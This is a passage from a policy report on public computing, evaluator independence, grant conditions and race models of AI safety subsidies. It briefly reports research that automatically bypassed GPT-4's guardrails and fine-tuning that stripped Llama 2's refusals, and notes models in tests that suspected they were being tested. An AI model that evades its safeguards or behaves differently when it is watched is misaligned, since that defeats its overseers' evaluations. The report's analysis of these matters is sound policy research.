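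Kenya did more in the third exercise, on AI agents. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent would use in them. France's was the only other institute outside the leading group to contribute new tasks. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own guides. Kenya had more say over the content, but there is no record that it ran a model or has the right to repeat the test.

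This mattered for the results because the exercise used AI models as automatic scorers, which disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice bad scoring in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the scorer. The documents don't show that a Kenyan-run test would have scored better, though that is a reasonable guess.

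Income doesn't fully explain who ran the models. Canada has no documented model run in any of the three exercises, while Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran tests in at least one. Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles, and the published reports may omit some work.

Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct model access and computing, leadership of at least one part of the test, and written terms that last several years. For open-weight models, the access and computing would cost little. Gemma 2 27B fits in the memory of one Isambard-AI chip, so the Kenyan institute could have repeated that half of the multilingual test with little computing. But it would have trouble getting even that from the big public programmes, because the British, American and European ones all restrict applicants by country and Kenya doesn't seem to qualify for any.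 A government that wants useful joint tests could offer partner institutes a few thousand GPU-hours from its own reserved share.

### Free credits from the company under test

For closed models, evaluators mostly depend on the developers. Many developers run programmes that give researchers free or cheaper use of their APIs. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, August 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found such programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection. Researchers explained their project and waited about four to six weeks for an answer.

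Companies also contributed through the American NAIRR pilot, to which Microsoft donated $20 million in computing credits and OpenAI $1.25 million in API credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Microsoft's gift was about a quarter of the private contributions that Davies and Vipra counted. Anthropic donated credits too, but Harrington and Vermeulen report that those credits weren't for research on model safety.

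Credits make some research possible. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two standard tests into six African languages for a benchmark called Uhura. It ran the tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with free credits from OpenAI. Several of the co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published its results, but it could only send the models questions and read their answers, and the companies could have ended its access at any time.

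The terms give researchers reason to avoid results that might embarrass the company providing the computing. Adan and colleagues compared the programmes that the African projects had used and found none with long-term access that renews automatically, so researchers have to reapply. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. A researcher with an embarrassing result can't tell whether it will count against the next application. Even without a threat from the company, a cautious researcher may pick a safer topic from the start. Harrington and Vermeulen add that a company choosing among applicants can favour work that suits its own priorities or threatens its business less.

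Researchers can also lose their accounts while a project is running. Developers forbid users to extract harmful output, which safety testers often try to do. Harrington and Vermeulen cite an earlier study that found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts of people doing public-interest research. Suspensions seemed to be rare, and OpenAI let users appeal, but few of the companies had an adequate appeals process.

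Adan and colleagues don't report a company withdrawing credits because of a published result. Such a decision would be hard to detect, since a company can turn down the next application without giving a reason. The effect on findings is therefore inferred from incentives. It is plausible, but nobody has measured how many studies it has changed or prevented.

The companies have a good case for some control. A safety tester trying to get weapon instructions from a model looks the same to its developer as a criminal who wants the weapon. OpenAI and Microsoft detected a hacking group by monitoring users' requests. Developers also fear that testers will leak what a model can do before its release. AISI's accident with hacking agents in July 2026 shows that even a professional evaluator can do harm when restrictions are loosened.

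These reasons justify checking who the researchers are and how they work, but not leaving the terms for renewal and publication unclear. A developer could vet a team once, promise access for a fixed period, and let the team publish whatever it finds after a short delay for fixing security holes. Developers have already relaxed their rules for testers. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI provided special access so that people wouldn't be banned for inappropriate prompts. The organisers used secure laptops and had a procedure for reporting weaknesses.

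A public programme could reduce the dependence by buying API access instead of accepting it as a gift. OpenAI's $1.25 million is a small sum for a national science agency. A company can also suspend paying customers, so the contract would need to protect testing and publication.

Company money can also pass through an intermediary, but that protection doesn't always last. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies, and the non-profit Meridian Institute managed it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grants may be as good as before, but the developers' association now handles money for research on its members' products.

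### Between winning access and using it

Even a generous award may go unused. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026), a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, examined what academic access programmes tell researchers about the steps between winning access and starting work. She saved the public pages of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept ten. Six came from AI developers and three from universities or a university consortium, and the tenth was the NAIRR pilot. Of the five she dropped, three had passed their deadlines and two didn't mention AI on the saved page.

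Two AI-assisted passes then coded the ten programmes separately on ten points, without seeing each other's answers. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements that only a university could meet. Both passes found just three in total. Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply, but they were vaguer about what happened afterwards:

| What the public page left out | First pass | Second pass |
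|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Who is liable for how people use it | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A clear route to use without further university approval | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The figures for duration are the most reliable, because the two passes agreed on every programme. They agreed on only half of the programmes for the last item. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.28 for that item and 0.36 for liability. One pass counted 54 eligibility conditions and the other 37, with a kappa of 0.23. The "8 or 9 of 10" includes cases in which the coder wasn't sure, so it doesn't mean that researchers actually got stuck in eight or nine programmes.

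The two passes can agree fully and still be wrong, because both used the same saved pages. Neither recorded a stated duration for NAIRR, although the pilot's calls give projects six or twelve months. Terms can also improve quickly. Adan and colleagues couldn't find a duration for OpenAI's researcher programme in December 2025, but the page Lavinda saved nine months later gave one year.

Lavinda also describes her own award, a 25-seat workspace for her research team at an unnamed US university. The university told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so she wrote to ask whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data. Her request generated a ticket, but she had no substantive reply after 18 days, or by the time she published. This is a single case that she reported herself, so it can't show how common such delays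 are. But the provider could count the workspace as awarded while the team still had no permission to use it.

The same thing could happen with GPU-hours, since a group that wins time on a public machine may need its university's approval for the data or students involved. Delay does more harm when access lasts only three months, as on Britain's general route. Lavinda suggests that programmes report the share of awards that people use, the time to first use, and whether the work is still going after about 90 days. Funders could collect this in the progress reports many already require, so a safety programme would learn whether its evaluators had run any tests.

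### A cluster for safety research only

The closest example of computing tied fully to safety is privately funded. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, gives researchers free use of a cluster that it runs on charitable money. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* limit the cluster to approved projects on machine learning safety. They exclude work that improves a model's general capabilities and work that makes a model safer only by making it better overall. Anyone who uses the cluster for something else faces temporary or permanent suspension.

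CAIS reviews projects three times a year, in February, June and October, just after the main conference deadlines. Researchers can request one or two four-month periods. They must report their progress at each review, and extensions depend partly on what they have produced. Within those limits, GPU-hours are not capped, but a single job needs special permission to run for more than 48 hours. These rules set the duration of access and provide a check on use, two things Lavinda found missing elsewhere.

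The Center for AI Safety (2024) reports that the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of 2024, including 77 papers that year. If the cluster had its usual advertised size of 256 chips throughout 2024, that year's papers used at most about 29,000 GPU-hours each on average. That is about a seventh of what AISI gave Geodesic, and on older chips. Some of these papers would have appeared without the cluster, and the count doesn't show whether any of them made a model safer.

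Several of the papers were clearly unwelcome to developers, which is a better sign that the cluster supports research that company credits can't be relied on to support. One team showed that it could automatically bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models. Another spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 until it refused less than 1 percent of harmful requests. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* presents both as highlights.

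The same list shows how broadly "safety" can be interpreted. It includes a method for detecting malicious Android apps, which is ordinary computer security, and the discovery that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that "B is A", which is a finding about how models learn in general. CAIS accepts other subjects if applicants explain why they matter for safety. It has also argued that scores on most safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general capabilities, which explains both why it wants a strict rule and why the rule is hard to apply. CAIS has specialists to judge borderline cases every four months. A ministry would need many more specialists to apply the same rule to a whole national machine, so the rule makes more sense for a reserved share.

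Users of the cluster are independent of developers but not of CAIS, which approves their projects and can cut off their access. CAIS isn't neutral, because its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. A company that dislikes a paper from the cluster could cite this to question its findings, even though authors control their conclusions and CAIS asks them to print a disclaimer.

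Size is the bigger problem. By April 2025, CAIS's application form was closed to new requests, and it had been meant mainly for professors because capacity was limited. By that September, new outside users needed an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. The cluster also appears to have shrunk. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster* later listed only 80 chips, on Oracle cloud servers. Eighty chips can deliver about 700,000 GPU-hours a year, 1.5 percent of Isambard-AI's total. A state could match the whole cluster by reserving a very small share of such a machine.

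Philanthropic funding hasn't removed the need for developers' help with closed models. Schmidt Sciences started its safety programme in February 2025 with $10 million and 27 projects, and offered grantees computing from CAIS and API access from OpenAI. One grantee, Bo Li of the University of Illinois, planned to study how much model access different kinds of evaluation need, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences*. The findings would help public programmes decide when to buy chips and when to negotiate access to models.

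### Illinois will need more evaluators

Demand for people who can examine frontier developers is about to grow. On 6 July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

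A public supercomputer is of little use for these audits, which will check the company more than the model. Auditors must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, and assess its internal controls. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits confirm that companies meet their own standards, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The law gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but lets the company keep the review on its premises and restrict note-taking.

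The law is likely to raise demand for model testing more indirectly. Developers must describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and must state publicly with each new model how far outside evaluators took part, even if none did. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as releasing it, so developers can give testers early access without having to publish a report.

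Audit firms will need staff or contractors who understand frontier model safety, and some of the professional testers who already complain of too little time will probably move to this better-funded work. That could leave fewer people for evaluations that no developer has ordered. Public compute can help by letting new evaluators gain experience on open-weight models before the first audits begin.

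The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a testing group that relies on a developer's free credits for its other research could audit that developer. Groups that use public GPU-hours and pay for their own API access would avoid this uncertainty.

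## Conditions on federal AI grants and chip subsidies

Public GPU-hours keep an evaluator independent of AI developers only while the government sticks to its own terms. Most public compute programmes are too new to show whether governments do that, so older American subsidies provide better evidence. Federal agencies have funded AI projects through grants for more than a decade but have rarely attached conditions about AI. Since 2022 the government has also paid companies to build chip factories under contracts with many conditions, though it dropped most of Intel's within nine months.

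### Nine notices out of 407

In 2023 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development gave public housing officials money to fight crime, including by installing security cameras. Some officials used the cameras on their own tenants, with facial recognition, and gathered evidence for evictions. When members of Congress asked the department to intervene, it answered that nobody had broken a rule because the grant had none about AI. The department then banned automated surveillance in future grants. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) begins with this case because an agency can rarely add terms once it has started paying, so it has to consider them when it writes the notice of funding opportunity (NOFO), the document that invites applications.

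The two Cornell University researchers collected 40,514 such notices from 2009 to 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies. They searched for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found at least one in 633 notices. They then read those notices and discarded the ones that mentioned AI only in passing, which left 407.

Of these notices, 124 funded research on AI, 108 paid for education and training, 60 paid for an AI tool and six encouraged partnerships with companies. The other 109 suggested using AI for a different goal. The housing department, for example, proposed using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction.

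Only nine of the 407 set explicit terms for the use of AI. Some asked applicants to disclose how they would use it, while others discouraged or banned it. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a 2024 call on water pollution. The most interesting for AI safety, a 2018 National Institute of Justice call for tools against human trafficking, required winners to submit their prototypes for an outside audit at the end. No compute programme in Europe, the US, the UK, India or Canada seems to require a similar audit of the models people train on its machines.

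Nine out of 407 isn't a failure rate, because some grants, such as those for AI apprenticeships, hardly need a safety clause, and Bateyko and Levy didn't count general rules on data or civil rights unless the agency applied them to AI. The study also leaves out NSF and the National Institutes of Health, probably because they publish their notices on their own sites, so it doesn't cover the NAIRR pilot. It is more worrying that 25 notices concerned policing, education, health care and similar fields. A federal agency that bought AI for such uses might have to test it first and monitor it afterwards, but it doesn't have to when it pays somebody else to use AI.

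The White House budget office exempted grants from its 2024 rules on risky government AI even though advocacy groups had asked for the rules to cover them, so the choice appears to have been deliberate. The Trump administration's replacement rules also leave out grants. But Biden's executive order on AI also led to a biosecurity policy that did put risk controls on federal grants. A government can therefore attach a safety check to research money across many agencies when it considers the danger serious and can describe it.

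Conditions also need to be enforced. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that agencies recover money over procedural faults but almost never withhold it when a grantee breaks the substantive terms. It gives the example of predictive policing grants, which required compliance with civil rights law. Senators found that the Justice Department hadn't checked whether the grantees' AI complied.

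### What makes something a condition

Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, define a condition as a change in behaviour that the state asks of a firm in return for a benefit, beyond what the benefit already rewards. Under this definition, a subsidy for building a chip factory has no condition if the company only has to build the factory, but it does if the company must also provide childcare for the construction workers.

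They describe any such condition by four questions:

- Which behaviour does it target? The state may want affordable access to the product, movement towards a public goal such as lower emissions, a share of profits, or reinvestment in research and training.
- Does the same rule apply to everyone, or does each firm negotiate?
- How do the state and the firm divide losses and gains?
- What can an official measure, and who does the measuring?

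Since the 1980s, Israel has paid up to half the cost of companies' research projects, with a committee approving about 70 percent of applications. A company repays the grant with interest only if the project succeeds, through royalties on the resulting sales that start at 3 percent. It must also manufacture in Israel, and if it moves production abroad, the most it can owe rises to three times the grant.

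Mazzucato and Rodrik cite a 2002 study in which each extra dollar of subsidy led companies to spend 41 cents more of their own money on research in the long run. That is evidence for the subsidy as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the royalties or the local-production rule. Some economists think the local-production rule wastes money by keeping production where it costs more. The royalty is still a good model of a return obligation that officials can check, because they need only a sales figure.

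The two economists set out to describe their cases rather than prove which conditions work. Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at Harvard who reviewed the 2026 journal version, goes further, concluding that conditions work when they are clear, someone can monitor them and the state enforces them. Italy's regional subsidies formally had ranked criteria and inspections, but clientelism and, in places, organised crime undermined them.

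### The terms in the CHIPS Act

The last case Mazzucato and Rodrik describe is the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion in incentives for domestic chip factories. In 2023 they noted that it was still unclear how easily the parties could amend the contracts.

Congress wrote some of the terms into the law. Recipients may not significantly expand chipmaking in a "foreign country of concern", such as China, for ten years, according to the funding notice quoted in *CHIPS Act*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. They can't spend the grant on dividends or share buybacks. They must also invest in their workers and the local community, according to the official notice, NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023).

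The Commerce Department attached further conditions to CHIPS Act funding. Companies that received over $150 million had to share with the government part of any cash flow that beat their forecasts by an agreed margin (ITPro, *Chipmakers receiving CHIPS Act funding ordered to share profits with US government*). Large recipients also had to plan affordable childcare for factory and construction workers. Intel promised discounts at more childcare centres and a trial scheme to reimburse hourly workers (The 19th, 2024). The contracts also had a clawback, which let the government recover money if a company didn't finish a project by a set date.

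Critics thought this was far too much. The columnist Ezra Klein called the habit "everything-bagel liberalism", meaning that the Biden administration loaded each programme with so many aims that it lost sight of the main one. In Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, three founders of the office that ran the programme answer him. Mike Schmidt, the office's first employee, sympathises with the broader criticism but says he spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies and perhaps 30 minutes of that on childcare.

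The terms that caused trouble covered wages and security. A 1931 law requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay the local going rate, and companies accepted the principle. But the office had urged them to start building before their awards were final, and taking the money applied the law to work already done. A company might have to trace 20,000 workers who had left the site and find out what each had earned. Rules on cybersecurity and Chinese equipment also took a lot of negotiation.

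These officials are judging their own programme, and nobody knows how fast it would have gone with fewer conditions. Their account is believable mainly because they concede so much about the wage law. The office also started with no staff and awarded $34 billion in under two and a half years, so the conditions can't have been crippling.

Schmidt attributes the difference to who controlled each condition. His office controlled the childcare term and could be flexible about it, whereas the Labor Department controlled the wage rules. A compute programme that made every allocation wait for a test by a separate safety institute could create the same bottleneck, especially if the institute has too few testers. The programme would need to set a deadline for the institute, and it shouldn't require the test for models that applicants have already trained.

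### What Intel no longer owes

Intel signed a subsidy contract worth up to $7.865 billion in November 2024. By August 2025 it had received about $2.2 billion, and the rest was due as its factories reached agreed milestones. President Trump had just portrayed Intel's chief executive as conflicted and unfit for the job. Within a couple of weeks, Trump announced that the government had secured a stake of about 10 percent in the company (Price and Liedtke, 2025).

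According to Intel, the government exchanged the unpaid $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a separate programme for military chips, for 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each. Five days later the two sides amended the contract. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, includes the full amendment.

| Term in the 2024 contract | After 27 August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Limits on expanding chipmaking in countries of concern | Kept |
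| No grant money for dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Worker and community commitments required by law | Kept until "completion" |
| Clawback for unfinished projects | Kept, but "completion" redefined |
| Share of unexpectedly high profits | Deleted |
| Payment by milestone | Deleted, and the unpaid $5.7 billion released |
| Annexes on programme rules, wages, reporting and workforce funding | Deleted, though the law itself still applies |

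The clawback remains in the agreement but no longer has any practical effect. Under the new definition, Intel completes its projects once its total spending on them reaches the maximum award of $7.865 billion, and Intel certified in the same deal that it had already spent at least that much. On a plain reading, the projects were therefore complete before any of the unfinished factories had opened, and the worker commitments, which last only until completion, may have lapsed too. Intel can also move money between sites, up to a limit of $3 billion per project, so the $1.5 billion meant for Ohio could go to Arizona or Oregon.

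The childcare promises were presumably dropped along with the workforce terms, because the law calls for investment in workers but doesn't mention childcare. In general, the terms dropped were those the department had added in its notice and contract, not those Congress had written into the statute.

The deal can reasonably be defended on the grounds that shares may well earn taxpayers more than the profit-sharing clause, which the department had expected to matter only for projects that far exceeded their forecasts. But the stake brings no board seat or right to information, and the government has agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. The reporting annex is also gone, so the government has less right to know what Intel is doing than it had before the deal.

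Giving up a funding condition in exchange for equity in an AI company would be worse if the condition were a safety test than if it were a profit share. A government can fairly swap a profit share for equity because both are claims on money, but equity can't replace the results of a test that was never run. If only a contract required the test, a minister who needed a quick deal with a developer could still make the swap.

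Recipients can't count on stable terms. *DOGE Interference in Federal Grantmaking Adds Burden, Uncertainty, and Risk*, from CBPP, a Washington think tank critical of the Trump administration, describes agencies changing the conditions of existing grants and terminating awards.

One way to stop a later government from waiving a condition is to put it in the law, as Congress did with the limits on China. Another is to require compliance before paying. KfW, a German state bank, lent money at low interest rates for energy-efficient buildings and wrote off part of the loan only after an expert had certified the finished building. No later government could waive the standard for a building that had already met it. Compute programmes could do something similar, since they allocate time in blocks of a few months. A start-up could get its first block immediately and its second after the government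 evaluator has tested its model.

### Tax credits and government contracts for safer AI

The largest AI developers don't need free time on a university computer, but they do pay taxes and sell to governments. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, of the University of Alabama, therefore want to use the tax system. They propose tax rewards for safety research, credits for customers who buy safe AI, and rising penalties for companies that don't comply, according to the abstract of their article reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. The penalties would pay for public safety research, which could include computing for independent evaluators.

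Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, relies on rewards rather than penalties, partly because he sees little support in Washington for mandates. He models his research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards work on rare diseases. He argues that drug companies already had money and that the Act's credit changed where they spent the next dollar. AI developers have a similar problem with priorities. OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing the company had secured at the time, but Arbel says the team got 1 to 2 percent.

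The credit for customers might take 10 percent off the cost of a certified AI service. It would give foreign developers a reason to seek certification, much as American energy-efficiency incentives led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies that lead on safety priority in federal contracts and faster security clearances. Governments spend about $13 trillion a year on procurement, according to the IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024), so even a slight preference could matter to a seller. Gaia-X's labels, by contrast, failed partly because no purchase depended on them.

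All these proposals require an official, or a certifier the official trusts, to decide what counts as safe. Arbel calls this the most serious objection to the research credit, because many safety scores rise simply from a model becoming more capable. He and Eyal propose audits, and he doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into capability research.

The last point is weak because a company wouldn't need a scheme; it could continue the same research and describe more of it as safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A credit large enough to influence how a research director uses new GPUs would also give the tax department a reason to classify more work as safety research.

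### What an official could check

The older incentives that Arbel admires had targets that were easier to measure. American law defines a rare disease mainly by how many people have it, and KfW compared a building's energy use with that of a standard new one. AI safety has no comparable measure yet. NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* argues that the successful examples of conditions in industrial policy come mostly from East Asia in the 1980s and 1990s. South Korean officials, for example, could count exports. The paper also argues that the debate pays too little attention to how uncertain technology changes what makes a good condition.

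A contract that required a recipient to use a fixed share of its computing for safety would encourage the recipient to relabel other work as safety work, and even Anthropic's estimate of its own share relies on rough labels. A required score on a safety benchmark would quickly go out of date, which is why Arbel wants to revise his certificate once or twice a year.

A specific obligation is much easier to enforce than a general requirement that a model be safe. The contract could require the company to give a named evaluator access to the model 30 days before release, let the evaluator read the model's full reasoning, and accept that the evaluator will publish the results. An official with no training in AI could tell whether each of these happened. A company could still comply fully and release a dangerous model, because the contract requires it to provide information, not to make the model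 safe. That seems acceptable while nobody can define safety. The National Institute of Justice took this approach in 2018 when it asked for prototypes to audit instead of trying to define a safe one.

Even a simple obligation needs staff to administer it. One State Department notice in Bateyko and Levy's collection ruled out AI projects partly because the department had nobody who could evaluate them. The CHIPS office, by contrast, had $780 million for administration, about 2 percent of its incentives, and hired about 180 people. Two percent of the £1 billion that Britain plans to spend on its AI Research Resource would be £20 million.

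## Would subsidies with safety terms make AI developers safer?

A subsidy may undermine its own safety term, even if the government writes the term clearly and keeps it in force. Cheap computing lets a developer do more safety research but also build a more capable model, and rivals may hurry in response. The public programmes are too young, and their terms too weak, to show which effect is larger. Several researchers have instead built mathematical models of competing developers, which can at least show what the answer depends on.

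### Developers that split their computing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closest to the case of public compute, because their model lets a government change the price of computing. Several developers race to build an advanced AI system. Each buys computing and divides it between performance, meaning how capable its model is, and safety. Two formulas give the results:

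p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xp, Xs | Computing the developer spends on performance and on safety |
| p | Performance of its model |
| s | Safety, expressed as the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster |
| B, A | How much performance or safety the developer gets from a given amount of computing |
| β, α | How fast performance and safety grow with computing (at 0.5, four times the computing doubles the result) |
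| θ | How much harder safety gets as performance rises (at 1, doubling performance halves s) |

If s is 10, the odds are ten to one, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is 10/11, or 0.909. The performance formula has a good deal of experimental support, since AI systems have tended to improve with computing in this way. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the safety formula has far less. θ can also be negative, meaning that better performance makes safety easier. They suggest self-driving cars as a possible case, because few people would buy an unsafe one.

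In the model, a developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers, so one with twice its only rival's performance has a two-thirds chance of winning. The winner gets a prize unless a disaster happens, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Moving a chip from safety to performance improves a developer's own chance of winning, while its rivals bear part of the added risk. In one version of the model, any developer can cause the disaster, and in the other only the winner can.

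### When cheaper computing lowers safety

To see what a general price cut does, put the first formula into the second:

s = (A / B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ)

Suppose each developer now has c times as much computing, where c is greater than 1, and divides it as before. The extra safety computing multiplies s by c^α. The extra performance computing multiplies s by c^(−θβ), because a more capable model is harder to make safe. Together they multiply s by c^(α − θβ), so s rises only if α is greater than θβ, or equivalently if θ is below α/β.

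When α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. In the table, s starts at 10 and each developer gets four times as much computing for both purposes, which doubles performance in every case.

| | s | One developer avoids a disaster | Two such developers both avoid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 0.909 | 0.826 |
| After, θ = 0.5 | 14.1 (× 1.41) | 0.934 | 0.872 |
| After, θ = 1 | 10 (unchanged) | 0.909 | 0.826 |
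| After, θ = 1.5 | 7.1 (× 0.71) | 0.876 | 0.768 |

In the last row, cheaper computing has raised the chance of a disaster from about 17 to 23 percent without anyone becoming more reckless.

Developers can change the split between safety and performance computing. With θ at 1.5, a developer that uses four times as much performance computing could hold s at 10 by using eight times as much safety computing. If safety had been 6 percent of the total, its share would have to rise to about 11 percent. That seems manageable, but in a race, a developer that does it alone lowers its chance of winning.

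Jensen and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the splits. The program starts from a guess, finds each developer's best response to what the others last chose, and repeats until no developer wants to change. For identical developers, the results matched the algebra, with cheaper computing raising safety only if θ is below α/β.

This is a numerical check rather than a proof. They ran the program on many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them, so an untested combination could still contradict it. The same applies to their results on subsidies for a single developer.

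Nobody knows the value of θ, and it probably differs between dangers. Jensen and colleagues point to a 2022 study in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. That is mildly encouraging for offensive or harmful answers. But several models in AISI's experiments suspected they were being tested, which points the other way because a more capable model is probably better at noticing a test. If θ is above the line for the worst dangers, the economic model supports making computing more expensive, which is close to the argument for slowing AI development.

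### A discount for one developer

Public programmes usually choose whom to help, so the more relevant case is a discount for one developer. In the model, a large enough discount leaves rivals hardly able to compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about them and spend its cheap computing on safety. Jensen and colleagues found that such a discount can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as desired, provided developers care about winning a fixed prize and not about performance for its own sake.

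No public compute programme could afford this for a leading developer. In their examples of moderate subsidies, the favoured developer gets 50 percent off, which is between the maximum subsidies of 40 percent in India and two-thirds in Canada. Half of Anthropic's estimated 2025 bill for research and training compute is about $2 billion, well above the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Even a subsidy that large might not put Anthropic's rivals out of the race.

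Moderate subsidies can do harm, even when they go to a developer that is more careful than its rivals. Suppose two developers each start at s = 10, which gives a 0.826 chance of avoiding a disaster. A subsidy then lets the careful one raise its s to 15, while the other falls behind and cuts back on safety, lowering its s to 5. (These figures are invented, not results from the model.) The chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 0.781, even though the careful developer has become safer.

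How often this happens depends on what "careful" means. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the careful developer. If their beliefs are closer, subsidising the rival can be better. They also tried defining care as how bad a developer considers a disaster. In one example, the careful developer considered a disaster twice as bad as its rival did, and subsidising the rival was safer at every value of θ they plotted. The subsidy let the rival relax, and the careful developer cut few corners to keep up. When they made safety ten times as easy to produce and performance half as easy, subsidising the careful developer was better at high values of θ. A minister who wants to reward the more responsible of two companies would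 need to know quantities that nobody has measured.

Some evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simple race game were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also reacted to their opponent's last move. The game is far simpler than running an AI company, but the participants' behaviour matches the behaviour in the model.

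Many governments justify public compute as a way to help smaller companies compete with the dominant ones, but the model suggests that this can conflict with safety. Jensen and colleagues looked at two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same computing. When safety gets much harder with performance (high θ), subsidising the weaker developer brings the two closer together and increases the pressure on both. Subsidising the stronger one is better, though at the highest values of θ it is better to subsidise neither. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is better.

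Newer models give some support to the worry about close races. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more companies moves a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can pause. The leader races to some distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. A subsidy that helped the rival catch up sooner would presumably shorten the pause, although their model doesn't include subsidies.

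These results matter much less for the start-ups that get public computing. In the Jensen model with β at 0.5, a company with a ten-thousandth of a rival's performance computing wins about 1 percent of the time, which seems high. Doubling its computing raises that to about 1.4 percent. A leading developer would hardly change its plans in response, so a start-up grant probably has little effect on the race. The conflict would matter if a Gigafactory helped a European company get close to the frontier.

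### A discount in return for safety

The subsidies discussed so far come without conditions. Some contracts could instead trade a computing discount for a fixed level of safety, but Jensen and colleagues leave these for future work. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit are "probably much better". That is a reasonable guess, but the model doesn't test it.

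The formulas give a rough estimate of what such a contract would cost the recipient. In the example with θ at 1.5, a developer that raises its safety computing eightfold and its performance computing fourfold uses about 6 percent more computing in total than one that raises both fourfold. A generous discount could easily pay for that. Besides the risk that a later government waives it, the contract has two weaknesses. It doesn't bind the recipient's rivals, who can still cut corners on safety to catch up. Also, s is a probability that nobody can observe, so the contract would have to specify something else, such as access for testers or a share of computing for safety.

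A government could also subsidise safety work instead of computing in general. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. Both the seller and the buyers can pay for safety training. The seller tends to pay for too little, because it can't charge the buyers for all the benefit they get. Subsidising safety training raises total spending on it, but uses public money.

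The effect of a subsidy depends on who gets the money, though. In Tsoy's model, each business has a target level of safety and tops up whatever the seller provides. While the businesses are still topping up, a subsidy to the seller only replaces work they would have paid for themselves, so total safety stays the same. A public programme could waste money in the same way if it paid a developer for tests the developer would have run anyway. The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophes, and it assumes that regulators can enforce the rules perfectly.

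### Recipients outside the race

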